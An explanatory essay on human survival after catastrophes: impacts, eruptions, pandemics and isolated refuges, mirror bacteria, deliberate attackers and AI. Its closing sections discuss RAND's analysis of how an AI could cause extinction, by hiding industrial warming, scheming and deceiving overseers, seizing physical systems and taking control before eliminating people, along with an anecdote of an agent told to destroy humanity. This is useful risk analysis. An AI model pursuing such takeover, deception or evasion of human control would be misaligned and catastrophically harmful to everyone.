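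An event of that size would make ordinary farming impossible everywhere, including in Australia and New Zealand. Survival would depend on stored food, shelter from the first fires, and foods such as mushrooms that grow in the dark. A few million people would need very little of the world's stored food, as calculated for nuclear winter, but that food would have to escape the fires and last until crops could grow again. Some mammals, birds, turtles and crocodiles survived the impact 66 million years ago without the food stores people have. Salotti thinks a 100-kilometre asteroid could cause human extinction but expects some people to survive a 10-kilometre one. However, Baum warns that researchers have not closely studied the human consequences of large impacts.

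Asteroids are also the most predictable natural hazard. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the large ones that come near the Earth, and none of those is on course to hit it. The long-run average chance of an impact by an asteroid at least 1 kilometre across is about 1 in 5,000 per century. Toby Ord put the chance for the coming century at 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have ruled out most of the asteroids that could have been a threat. The largest asteroids are the easiest to find, so they account for even less of the remaining risk. No known near-Earth asteroid is close to 100 kilometres across.

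Comets from the outer Solar System are harder to deal with. Many take thousands of years to complete an orbit, so astronomers can't list them in advance and might see one only a year or two before it arrived. These comets account for a small share of impacts.

### Supervolcanoes and Toba

A supervolcanic eruption would bury the surrounding region in ash, but most of the ash in the air would fall within days. The danger to the rest of the world comes from sulphur gas, which forms tiny droplets in the stratosphere that reflect sunlight for months or years. Temperatures and rainfall would drop, and famine could follow. People could survive in much the same ways as in a nuclear winter, but the droplets would clear sooner than the soot in the largest war scenario in Xia's study.

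The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. It ejected around 10 trillion tonnes of material, ten times the threshold for a supervolcanic eruption in one widely used study. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that it had caused a volcanic winter and a crash in the human population. A climate model published in 2009 supported his argument, simulating cooling of 8 to 17°C.

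Later evidence suggests that people survived Toba much more easily than once thought. In a 2021 model, the parts of Africa where people lived cooled by less than 4°C. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no sign of a volcanic winter, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes show no genetic sign of a population crash at that time either, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Some of the climate records average over decades, so they could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery. But little evidence now supports the idea that Toba nearly drove humans extinct.

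This is reassuring about eruptions, but it slightly weakens the case that people would survive a nuclear winter. Luke Oman based his very low estimate of the risk from nuclear winter largely on people's survival of Toba. If most people then experienced only a few degrees of cooling, their survival is much weaker evidence that people could endure something colder.

### Flood basalts

In a flood basalt, lava pours from long cracks in the ground in repeated eruptions over hundreds of thousands of years. Geologists think these events played a significant part in three of the five largest mass extinctions. Sulphur from each major eruption could cool the climate for years, while carbon dioxide would build up, warming the climate and acidifying the oceans for far longer.

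The Laki eruption in Iceland in 1783 resembled a flood basalt eruption on a much smaller scale. It lasted eight months, and its gases poisoned grass and livestock. About a fifth of Iceland's population died in the famine that followed. A flood basalt can produce many thousands of times as much lava.

No refuge could store enough food for such an event, but it would unfold slowly enough for people to move away from the lava and, over generations, towards regions that remained suitable for farming. The greatest danger would be a burst of eruptions that ruined harvests worldwide for longer than stored food lasted. Flood basalts are so rare that humans have never lived through one. The survival of other large animals through past ones is only a rough guide, because those animals did not farm or build shelters but also did not depend on farms.

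### Exploding stars

A supernova is the explosion of a star. A gamma-ray burst is a narrow beam of intense radiation that some dying stars produce. It would harm the Earth only if it pointed this way, and it would arrive without warning because the radiation travels at the speed of light. The atmosphere would stop most of the gamma rays, but they would break up nitrogen and oxygen molecules high in the air. The fragments would form nitrogen oxides, which would destroy ozone and let in more of the Sun's ultraviolet light.

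A stellar explosion close enough to sterilise the Earth's surface fits Baum's description of stellar explosions as the only known natural catastrophe that nobody could survive, but more distant ones would have milder effects. In 2005 Adrian Melott's research group modelled a burst about 6,500 light years away and found that it would destroy roughly a third of the world's ozone, with significant losses lasting more than five years. Crops and plankton would suffer badly, but people could grow food under glass, which blocks most of the harmful ultraviolet light. The chance that a stellar explosion causes human extinction is therefore lower than the tiny chance that one damages the Earth.

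### A bottleneck 900,000 years ago?

Genetic evidence might reveal near-extinctions that left no other trace. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed DNA from 3,154 living people with a method called FitCoal. FitCoal estimates past population size from the number of people who carry the newer variant at each point where people's DNA differs. This works because the balance of rare and common variants depends on how large the population was. They concluded that the ancestors of everyone alive today fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals roughly 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. The total population would have been larger, since not everyone breeds.

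In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) noticed that the genetic signal appeared in African populations but not in others, which was odd because all of these populations had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago. They then invented a population history that had a mild decline and no severe bottleneck, but would leave almost the same balance of variants as the history Hu and colleagues had proposed. When they ran FitCoal on data from this invented history, it wrongly inferred a sharp bottleneck. Two other methods roughly recovered the invented history.

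The original claim has other problems too. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. Both models assume a single population in which anyone could have children with anyone else. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* reports a much better fit for a model in which two ancestral populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 290,000 years ago.

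Fossils leave it unclear whether there was a human population bottleneck around 900,000 years ago. *Hominin population bottleneck coincided with migration from Africa* (Muttoni and Kent, 2024) discusses the small number of African sites from that time. There may be few sites because few people were alive, because little has survived, or because archaeologists have not found what did. The genetic evidence for this bottleneck now looks weak.

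### What a near-extinction would show

If the bottleneck was real, estimates of natural extinction risk should be somewhat higher, because our ancestors would have come close to extinction at least once in 2 million years. The bottleneck would also show that a small population can survive for a very long time.

The ancient population crash would be much weaker evidence about a sudden disaster today. According to the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the suggested cause was Africa's climate becoming colder and drier. Such a change could have reduced the population over many generations. Hu and colleagues estimated that the population fell by 98.7%. The same proportional loss from 8 billion people would leave about 104 million.

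Our ancestors were also not the only humans alive at the time. The archaeologist Nicholas Ashton objected that fossils and tools found elsewhere do not fit a worldwide population crash. Hu and colleagues replied that the people living in Europe and Asia then may have no living descendants. If they are right, our ancestors could have died out 900,000 years ago and other humans would still have been alive.

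## Could a pandemic reach every isolated group?

A natural pandemic is very unlikely to cause human extinction, because travellers would have to carry the disease to every isolated group and it would have to kill nearly everyone it infected. An engineered disease might be deadlier, but it would still need a way to reach people who have no visitors. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, might reach them through soil, water and dust.

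### Distance and contact

A bomb's blast weakens with distance, but an infection multiplies again in each person who catches it. An infected person who flies from London to Sydney can start an outbreak there as bad as the one at home. A group's safety therefore depends on how often people visit it.

Suppose each visit to an isolated group has the same small chance, v, of bringing the disease in. If the group receives k visits while the disease is circulating elsewhere, its chance of escaping is

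(1 − v)^k

With one visit a week and a 1% chance that each visit brings in the disease (v), the group has about a 59% chance of escaping infection for a year, but only a 0.5% chance of escaping for ten. Quarantine reduces v. If it stopped 99 of every 100 infections that would otherwise get in, the chance of escaping for ten years would rise to about 95%. Only a group with no visits can be sure of avoiding a disease that depends on human carriers.

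Isolation may not have to last long, because a disease that either kills people or leaves them immune eventually runs out of people to infect. Measles, for example, needs a population of several hundred thousand to keep circulating. The Faroe Islands, with fewer than 8,000 people, had no measles for 65 years until a traveller brought it from Copenhagen in 1846. It infected about three-quarters of the islanders within months, then died out. After a pandemic that killed most of humanity, the remaining groups might be too small and scattered to sustain such a disease. In that case, they would be safe once the outbreaks elsewhere had ended, unless the disease could also survive in animals or the environment.

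### Spreading and killing

Even a very infectious disease misses some people. Epidemiologists write R for the number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of people who never catch the disease, x, satisfies

x = e^(−R(1 − x))

If R is 3, about 6% of people escape infection, or 480 million out of 8 billion. If R is 10, about one person in 22,000 does, or 360,000 people. The model assumes that everyone mixes at random and that nobody changes their behaviour. In reality, some people live far from everyone else, and most people would stay at home or close their borders once they saw how deadly the disease was, so more would escape.

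The disease would also have to kill nearly everyone who caught it. Untreated rabies does, and chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that no existing disease combines the worst levels of spread, deadliness and resistance to treatment. A disease that infected 95% of people and killed all of them would still leave 400 million people alive.

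A disease that killed 99.99% of everyone alive would have to infect at least that share of people, and 800,000 would still survive. Some survivors would be resistant people scattered among the dead, but others would live in communities the disease never reached. Those communities would still have their families, food supplies and skills, so they would have much better prospects than the same number of people picked at random from the world's cities.

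Evolution tends to keep diseases from becoming extremely deadly. People who die quickly have less time to infect others, so milder strains often spread further. This tendency is weakest for diseases that live mainly in other animals. Rabies spreads through dogs, bats and other mammals, so killing people barely affects its spread. But because people hardly ever pass rabies to one another, it cannot cause a human pandemic.

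### Animals that disease has wiped out

Disease can cause extinction. Katherine Smith and colleagues found that it had contributed to about 3.7% of known species extinctions since 1500. Most of the examples Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention are amphibians, and the only mammal is a species of rat from Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. The species disappeared within a few years of black rats arriving by ship around 1900. It lived only on that island, which covers about 135 square kilometres, so there was no separate population that could have escaped the disease.

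The amphibians are a more worrying case, because some of the species that died out had lived in many separate streams and ponds. The fungus responsible infects hundreds of species and kills some much more readily than others. Hardier frogs can carry it to the last members of a vulnerable species, and it can survive for a time in water. A disease that persists in other hosts or in water can keep spreading even as its victims become rare. Most diseases that spread well among people have no comparable reservoir, but some do, including influenza, which also infects birds.

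### Peoples without immunity

Some of the worst epidemics in history followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, where people had no immunity to smallpox, measles and several other diseases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite population losses of 86% for the Massachusett, 95% for the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% for the Western Abenaki. War, hunger and displacement made the epidemics worse. The Western Abenaki still have living descendants, and a 98% loss of the world's population today would leave about 160 million people.

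Oceans had protected these peoples from European diseases for thousands of years, so they had not acquired immunity. Today's largely uncontacted peoples are vulnerable for the same reason, but they would be at less of a disadvantage against a completely new disease, because nobody else would be immune to it either.

### Islands and remote villages in 1918

The 1918 influenza reached almost every human community. Within five days that November, it killed 72 of the 80 adults in Brevig Mission, a remote Alaskan village that people still travelled to.

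American Samoa recorded no deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic after its governor imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships. Western Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away, allowed a ship from Auckland to dock with sick passengers aboard and lost about a fifth of its population. The two territories had similar climates and closely related people, so the quarantine probably explains most of the difference.

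Australia also quarantined ships, but influenza got in by January 1919. The delay still seems to have helped. Australia's death rate was about a third of New Zealand's, possibly because the virus had become milder by then. In 1918 a determined government could keep influenza out for months or longer, but one infected ship could still bring it in.

### China and Western Australia during COVID-19

Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, examined Western Australia and China, which both kept COVID-19 rare for most of the pandemic's first two years even though neither is an island. Western Australia shares a long desert border with the rest of Australia. China, where the pandemic began, has the world's longest land border and touches 14 other countries.

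The table gives official totals up to 18 January 2022. They leave out unreported cases, and outside observers suspected that China was reporting too few deaths.

| Place | Cases per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.4 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.3 |
| New South Wales | 8,011 | 10.8 |
| United States | 19,553 | 254.9 |

Both places were what Baum and Adams call "open" refuges, which keep some contact with the outside world. Western Australia kept exporting iron ore, and mining made up almost half of its economy. China relied on mass testing and lockdowns to stop outbreaks after the virus got in. When two people who had crossed the border from Myanmar brought it back, the authorities tested more than 280,000 local residents.

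Omicron, a much more infectious variant, made isolation harder. Western Australia relaxed its border rules slightly in February 2022, and cases rose before it fully reopened in March, after 697 days of border controls. By then most people had received a vaccine, and the government judged that isolation was no longer worthwhile. Shanghai was still struggling to contain its outbreak in April, despite a lockdown strict enough to cause food shortages. Baum and Adams concluded that open refuges might not work against a disease as infectious as Omicron. China abandoned its zero-COVID policy that December, and the virus infected most of the population within about two months.

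Smaller and more remote places stayed free of COVID-19 for longer. Tokelau, a group of Pacific atolls with about 1,500 people and no airport, recorded its first case in December 2022, almost three years into the pandemic.

COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected, so it is an imperfect guide to a disease that might cause extinction. Baum and Adams point out that a deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to stay isolated. Western Australia would not reopen for tourism if most of the people it traded with were dying. But a deadlier disease could also kill the people who ran the quarantine. It could also stop trade, which continued in both China and Western Australia during COVID-19, and the loss of imported fuel, medicines and machine parts might force a refuge to reopen.

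Isolation therefore failed in many of these places, usually within a few months to three years. But to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach every one of them while still extremely deadly, including places that had seen what happened elsewhere and stopped all travel.

### Could engineering remove the natural limits?

Humanity's long survival is evidence about the risk from natural diseases, but not from designed ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that biotechnology might let someone combine dangerous traits that evolution keeps apart. A weapons programme could aim for deadliness from the start, whereas evolution favours pathogens that spread. Governments ran large biological weapons programmes during the twentieth century, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any tried to develop a weapon that could cause extinction.

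In *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, 80,000 Hours says it is possible that advanced biotechnology could produce a pandemic that kills more than half the world's population, and perhaps one that causes extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. He argued partly that far more people are gaining access to the technology, which makes it more likely that they will include one of the rare people who would want to use it to kill everyone.

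An engineered disease without the trade-off between spreading and killing would be deadlier, but it would still need a way to reach people who have no visitors. If it relied on human carriers, it would have to get past the barriers that protected American Samoa and Tokelau. This is why the more extreme scenarios usually involve spread through animals or the environment, or someone who deliberately targets isolated groups.

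### How the estimates were made

| Source of estimate | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 Oxford conference survey | Extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2008 Oxford conference survey | Extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 | 1 in 50 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory research | Extinction or permanent collapse, per century | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
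| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Extinction, per century | 1 in 7,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, biological warfare | Extinction, per century | 1 in 20,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next century | 1 in 30 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Biorisk experts, 2022 | Extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 | 1 in 100 |

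The highest and lowest estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics differ by a factor of about 20,000. Most of the difference comes from guesses about quantities nobody has observed, but some arises because Ord's figure includes catastrophes that people survive.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate is a good example. They start with a finding that attacks with chemical and biological weapons become about a third as common each time the death toll rises tenfold. Extending that pattern implies that about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assume one attack a year, and that a tenth of those enormous attacks would eventually cause extinction:

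1 × 0.000014 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 a year

The first part of this calculation has the same weakness as Hanson's curve for wars, because it extends a pattern far beyond any recorded event. The last number, a one-in-ten chance that the survivors would die out, matters even more here, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie do not derive it. An attack that killed 5 billion people today would leave about 3 billion. If the true chance that they would die out were one in 10,000, the estimate would be a thousand times lower. Because the calculation assumes this chance, it can't help settle whether people would survive such a pandemic.

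Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory estimate has a similar gap. They multiply the annual chance that an accident or deliberate misuse of research would start a pandemic by a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pandemic would be an existential catastrophe. They call the 1 in 10,000 figure somewhat arbitrary, although they think it is very conservative, and they present all their results as rough first guesses.

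Surveys rely on judgement instead of these calculations. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median estimate a hundred times lower than the biorisk experts did. The superforecasters may have known too little about biology, but there were only 14 biorisk experts, and the organisers had recruited some of the tournament's experts because they already studied catastrophic risks.

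### The sceptical reply

The philosopher David Thorstad, the most persistent critic of the high estimates, objects in *Exaggerating the risks* (2023) that Ord never explains in detail how engineered pathogens could produce a risk as high as 1 in 30. Ord suggests that states might develop extremely dangerous pathogens as a deterrent, but Thorstad thinks Ord offers too little evidence that they would or could. Thorstad also argues that most experts doubt that wider access to biotechnology will let small groups create radically new pathogens. He adds that disease has rarely driven mammals extinct, and that an extraordinary claim about humans needs much stronger evidence than Ord provides.

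Ord's defenders could reply that publishing a detailed account of how to cause extinction would be dangerous. That is a sensible reason not to publish one, and it makes the lack of a published scenario weaker evidence of safety for pandemics than it would be for asteroids. But outsiders cannot check an argument they have not seen, so it cannot justify a particular number to them.

Thorstad is right that nobody has publicly justified Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. But we can learn little about engineered diseases from his evidence on other mammals, because those mammals all faced natural diseases. One can reasonably think that an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any natural one and still put the chance of extinction well below Ord's estimate, because reaching isolated groups is a separate problem.

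### Why mirror bacteria are different

Many of the molecules in living things are either left-handed or right-handed. The two forms are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and do not fit in the same places. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), existing life could not evolve into such an organism, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once. Mirror bacteria could therefore exist only if people made them.

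In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror life. Several of them had previously seen doing so as a long-term goal of their field, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They changed their minds while working on a 299-page technical assessment of the dangers.

The scientists first worried about infection. Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) explains that human receptors might struggle to recognise mirror versions. Most antibiotics also depend on shape, so few would work against mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria can, which might have kept them from growing. But Yasmine Belkaid, one of the 38 scientists, says the group found that more nutrients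 would be available than people had thought.

Their second worry was that mirror bacteria could persist in the environment. Viruses and predatory microbes help keep ordinary bacteria in check, but they also rely on recognising shapes, so they might not attack mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium that could feed itself outside a living host might then spread through soil and water like an invasive species. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who warns that contaminated areas could become permanently uninhabitable.

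Isolation would protect people less from such an organism than from ordinary diseases. Wind, birds or ocean currents could still carry the bacteria to an island that turned away every ship. Waiting would not help either, because the bacteria would not need human hosts and could keep multiplying after most people had died. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' classification, mirror bacteria might begin as a vector risk but become a ubiquity risk, and also a habitat risk if they killed crops. WHO thinks treatments for people might be possible, but that protecting every vulnerable species and the environment probably would not be.

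All of this is inference from the biology of ordinary bacteria and from experiments with individual mirror molecules. Nobody knows how well a mirror bacterium would grow outdoors, or whether it could thrive in places as different as a desert, a polar island and a rainforest. The British government's science advisers have pointed out that mirror chemistry might also hinder infection, because bacteria often need molecules that fit those of their host. Mirror bacteria could therefore be a severe regional problem or no problem at all. But they are one of the few proposed biological threats with a plausible way to reach people who have no contact with outsiders.

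### The response through 2026

Nearly 100 people signed a statement at a February 2025 conference in Asilomar, California, according to ECOticias. They said nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible.

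These groups have more time than people usually get with a dangerous technology. WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. Stopping would also sacrifice little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror molecules may be useful in long-lasting medicines, but chemists can make them without a living mirror organism. It is harder to decide which earlier stages of research should also stop, since some of that work has other uses.

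Governments have done less, and by September 2026 none had passed a law against creating mirror life. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. It does not ban privately funded work, and doing so would require further legislation. The policy takes effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), which also reports concerns that the policy's wider restrictions on research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In Britain, the main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

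The research organisation RAND argues that waiting for an accident before regulating mirror life would be too late, because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises RAND's strategy, which recommends that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers, because secrecy or an agreement only among allies could start the race it was meant to prevent.

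## What changes when someone is trying to kill the survivors?

A deliberate attacker can find survivors and attack again, so being scattered protects people less than it would against an asteroid or a famine. But few people want everybody dead, and those who do would need helpers and would have to die themselves. An AI system might not have these limits. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could survive an AI that had taken control of the world.

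### Attacking more than once

An asteroid strikes once, wherever its orbit takes it. A person who wants to kill everybody can repeat the attack, and a group then has to survive every attempt. If each attack has a chance q of destroying any given group, the group's chance of surviving r attacks is (1 − q)^r. With n groups whose fates are otherwise independent, the chance that nobody survives is

P = (1 − (1 − q)^r)^n

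The table shows the result for 800 groups when each attack has a 90% chance of destroying any group that remains.

| Number of attacks | Groups expected to survive | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | practically zero |
| 2 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 92% |

These figures assume that every attack is equally effective. Later attacks might be more effective, because one captured group may know where several others are hiding. An attacker can also combine weapons so that one kills people another would miss. A disease may not reach an island that turns every ship away, but a bomb still can if the attacker knows where the island is.

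On the other hand, the groups that escape the first attack tend to be the best hidden. Suppose that 80 of the 800 groups are so remote that each attack has only a 10% chance of destroying them. About 52 of them would survive four attacks, and the expected number of survivors would not fall below one until the 42nd. The outcome therefore depends as much on how long an attacker can keep going as on how powerful the weapons are.

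### People who want everyone dead

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would like to exterminate humanity. But one person would find this much harder than a group would, and the members of a group would nearly all have to share the aim. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three sets of beliefs that might unite such a group:

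- Some religious and apocalyptic movements hold that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Many of their followers expect a chosen few to survive.
- Some extreme environmentalists think other species would be better off without people. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only humans. Others, such as the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, wanted to end industrial civilisation rather than the species.
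- A strict form of utilitarianism concerned only with reducing suffering could imply that ending all human life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view.

Many attackers would stop short of human extinction. A radical environmental group called RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of its own revolutionaries, so it could not use any weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable. Recruits reported the plot to the Chicago police in 1972.

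The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got much further. Its leader believed he had to bring about the apocalypse, and the cult tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. In 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation in the near to medium term. They think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that could both threaten humanity directly and plausibly be available to a small group, because microbes copy themselves. Advances in biotechnology are reducing the skill required. But a disease would still have to reach people who have no visitors, and attackers who caught it would be too ill to search for them.

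A small group might do more damage by preventing others from stopping a disaster. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a sympathiser inside NASA who sabotages a mission to deflect an asteroid. Someone could also let an infection into a refuge. Such sabotage takes much less skill than building a weapon that could kill everyone, but it matters only if another catastrophe is already happening or about to happen.

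Human attackers also depend on the society they are destroying. As it collapsed, they would lose the fuel, aircraft and communications they needed to find remote groups. If they survived in a shelter of their own, humanity would not be extinct until they had died too.

Governments have far greater resources. The Debrief quotes Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who thinks that today's nuclear weapons could probably not cause human extinction but that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly would. The country's leaders would have little reason to use it, since they would be among the dead. They might still build one as a deterrent, like the "Doomsday Machine" that the strategist Herman Kahn discussed in 1960. A false alarm or a technical fault could then set it off and kill people nobody had intended to kill.

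### RAND's search for a way to do it

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer explains in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then tried to disprove this.

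| Method | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | There are too few weapons to reach everybody |
| Pathogens | Extinction is possible, but its likelihood is unknown | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate warming | A true extinction threat | The AI would have to hide an enormous manufacturing effort |

An AI might start a nuclear war by using a role in launch decisions that a government had given it, deceiving the people in charge, or taking control of the weapons without authorisation. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if the AI launched all of the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000. The warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid impact 66 million years ago.

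The team was less sure about disease. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. It might not be able to, because the infrastructure it runs on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Combining methods would make the task easier, since a disease might not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres followed it.

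Deliberate warming came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that releasing less of them, by weight, than the plastic people make each year would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

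Such warming would be a ubiquity risk, present everywhere on Earth, so an attacker would not need to look for survivors. People in a refuge would have to stay there for centuries. The best chance of stopping the attack would be before or during the release. In 2018, scientists reported unexpected emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. The attack that Vermeer describes would need a total of more than 10,000 times that annual amount. The oceans would also delay the warming, because their upper layer takes decades to adjust and the deep water takes centuries or longer. This delay would give people some time to respond if they were still free to do so.

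### Four things an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause human extinction:

1. an objective to cause it
2. control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to continue without people to maintain it.

They thought someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

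RAND's requirement for an objective is too strict if it means that the AI must value human extinction for its own sake. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the familiar example of a superintelligent AI designed to make paperclips, which might kill people because they could interfere or because it could use the materials they depend on. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that badly specified objectives can produce catastrophic behaviour without any hostility. An AI that needed people out of its way would have killing them as an intermediate goal, which could satisfy RAND's requirement. But an AI that used up everything people need to live could kill them without any such goal.

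Present systems show some signs of meeting these conditions, but to very different degrees. A person could supply the objective. In April 2023, an anonymous user instructed an AI agent built on OpenAI's models to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter, but could not obtain any. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, in which people either use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it.

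The evidence of deception is clearer. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive. However, misleading a tester is much easier than hiding a worldwide project from governments and scientists for years.

Hacking might give an AI some control of physical systems. Participants in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that AI systems were becoming able to plan, act and adapt over time, and that even brief autonomy might speed up cyber operations. RAND has warned that a software update could be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. But an AI that hacked into a factory would still need raw materials and workers to run it.

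Little evidence suggests that an AI could keep operating without people. In January, the participants still considered AI systems unreliable on longer tasks. The systems have since become more reliable on software tasks, but people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories that every AI system depends on.

### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had overlooked the easiest route, in which an AI takes control without killing everyone first and then causes extinction by any means, over any length of time. In May 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000. The Observatory also saw no reason why a highly capable AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND had studied.

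The example of Rotterdam leaves out the German army, which had already invaded, and an AI would need some comparable way of enforcing its threats. But the argument about time is strong. Unless some group is completely safe, the chance of extinction in the formula for repeated attacks approaches 100% as the number of attacks grows, however well the groups are hidden. An AI in control could also make people keep its power stations running until machines could replace them. This would avoid the problem RAND found with a sudden pandemic, which would kill the workers the AI still needed.

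A ruling AI could have the power to kill everyone without having a reason to do it. If its chance of killing everyone were 1 in 10,000 each year, and that risk never went away, the chance that it would do so within 10,000 years would be about 63%. But an AI with a stable objective that included keeping people alive might never kill them.

Under the definition used so far, a takeover followed by extinction centuries later would still be a single catastrophe if the killing were a reasonably predictable result of the takeover. For example, an AI might take control because people were obstructing its plans, then kill everyone 200 years later when it no longer needed their labour. This differs from an asteroid striking after a nuclear war has destroyed the ability to deflect it, because the asteroid would have come anyway, whereas the AI could kill everyone only because it had taken control. If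 the AI ruled peacefully for 10,000 years and then changed its objective for some unforeseeable reason, the change would be better classed as a separate event.

People might also lose control without an obvious trigger. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) contrasts Nick Bostrom's warning about an uncontrollable superintelligence with an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people are more likely to lose influence gradually. AI would take over more and more of the economy, culture and government, perhaps without any hostility. Permanently losing that influence would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died.

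Most losses of control would be much less serious. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. That could include an incident that engineers end within a day. The Observatory's argument applies only if people cannot regain control.

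### Would superintelligence make refuges useless?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the strongest claim about AI. It argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI better than people at practically every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that nobody chose, and think keeping people alive would rarely be the best way to achieve them. They do not claim to know how the AI would win, just as someone playing chess against a much stronger program can predict that they will lose without knowing which moves will beat them.

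Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would kill people, partly to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. They say its industry could also consume the Earth's resources and produce enough waste heat to make the planet uninhabitable.

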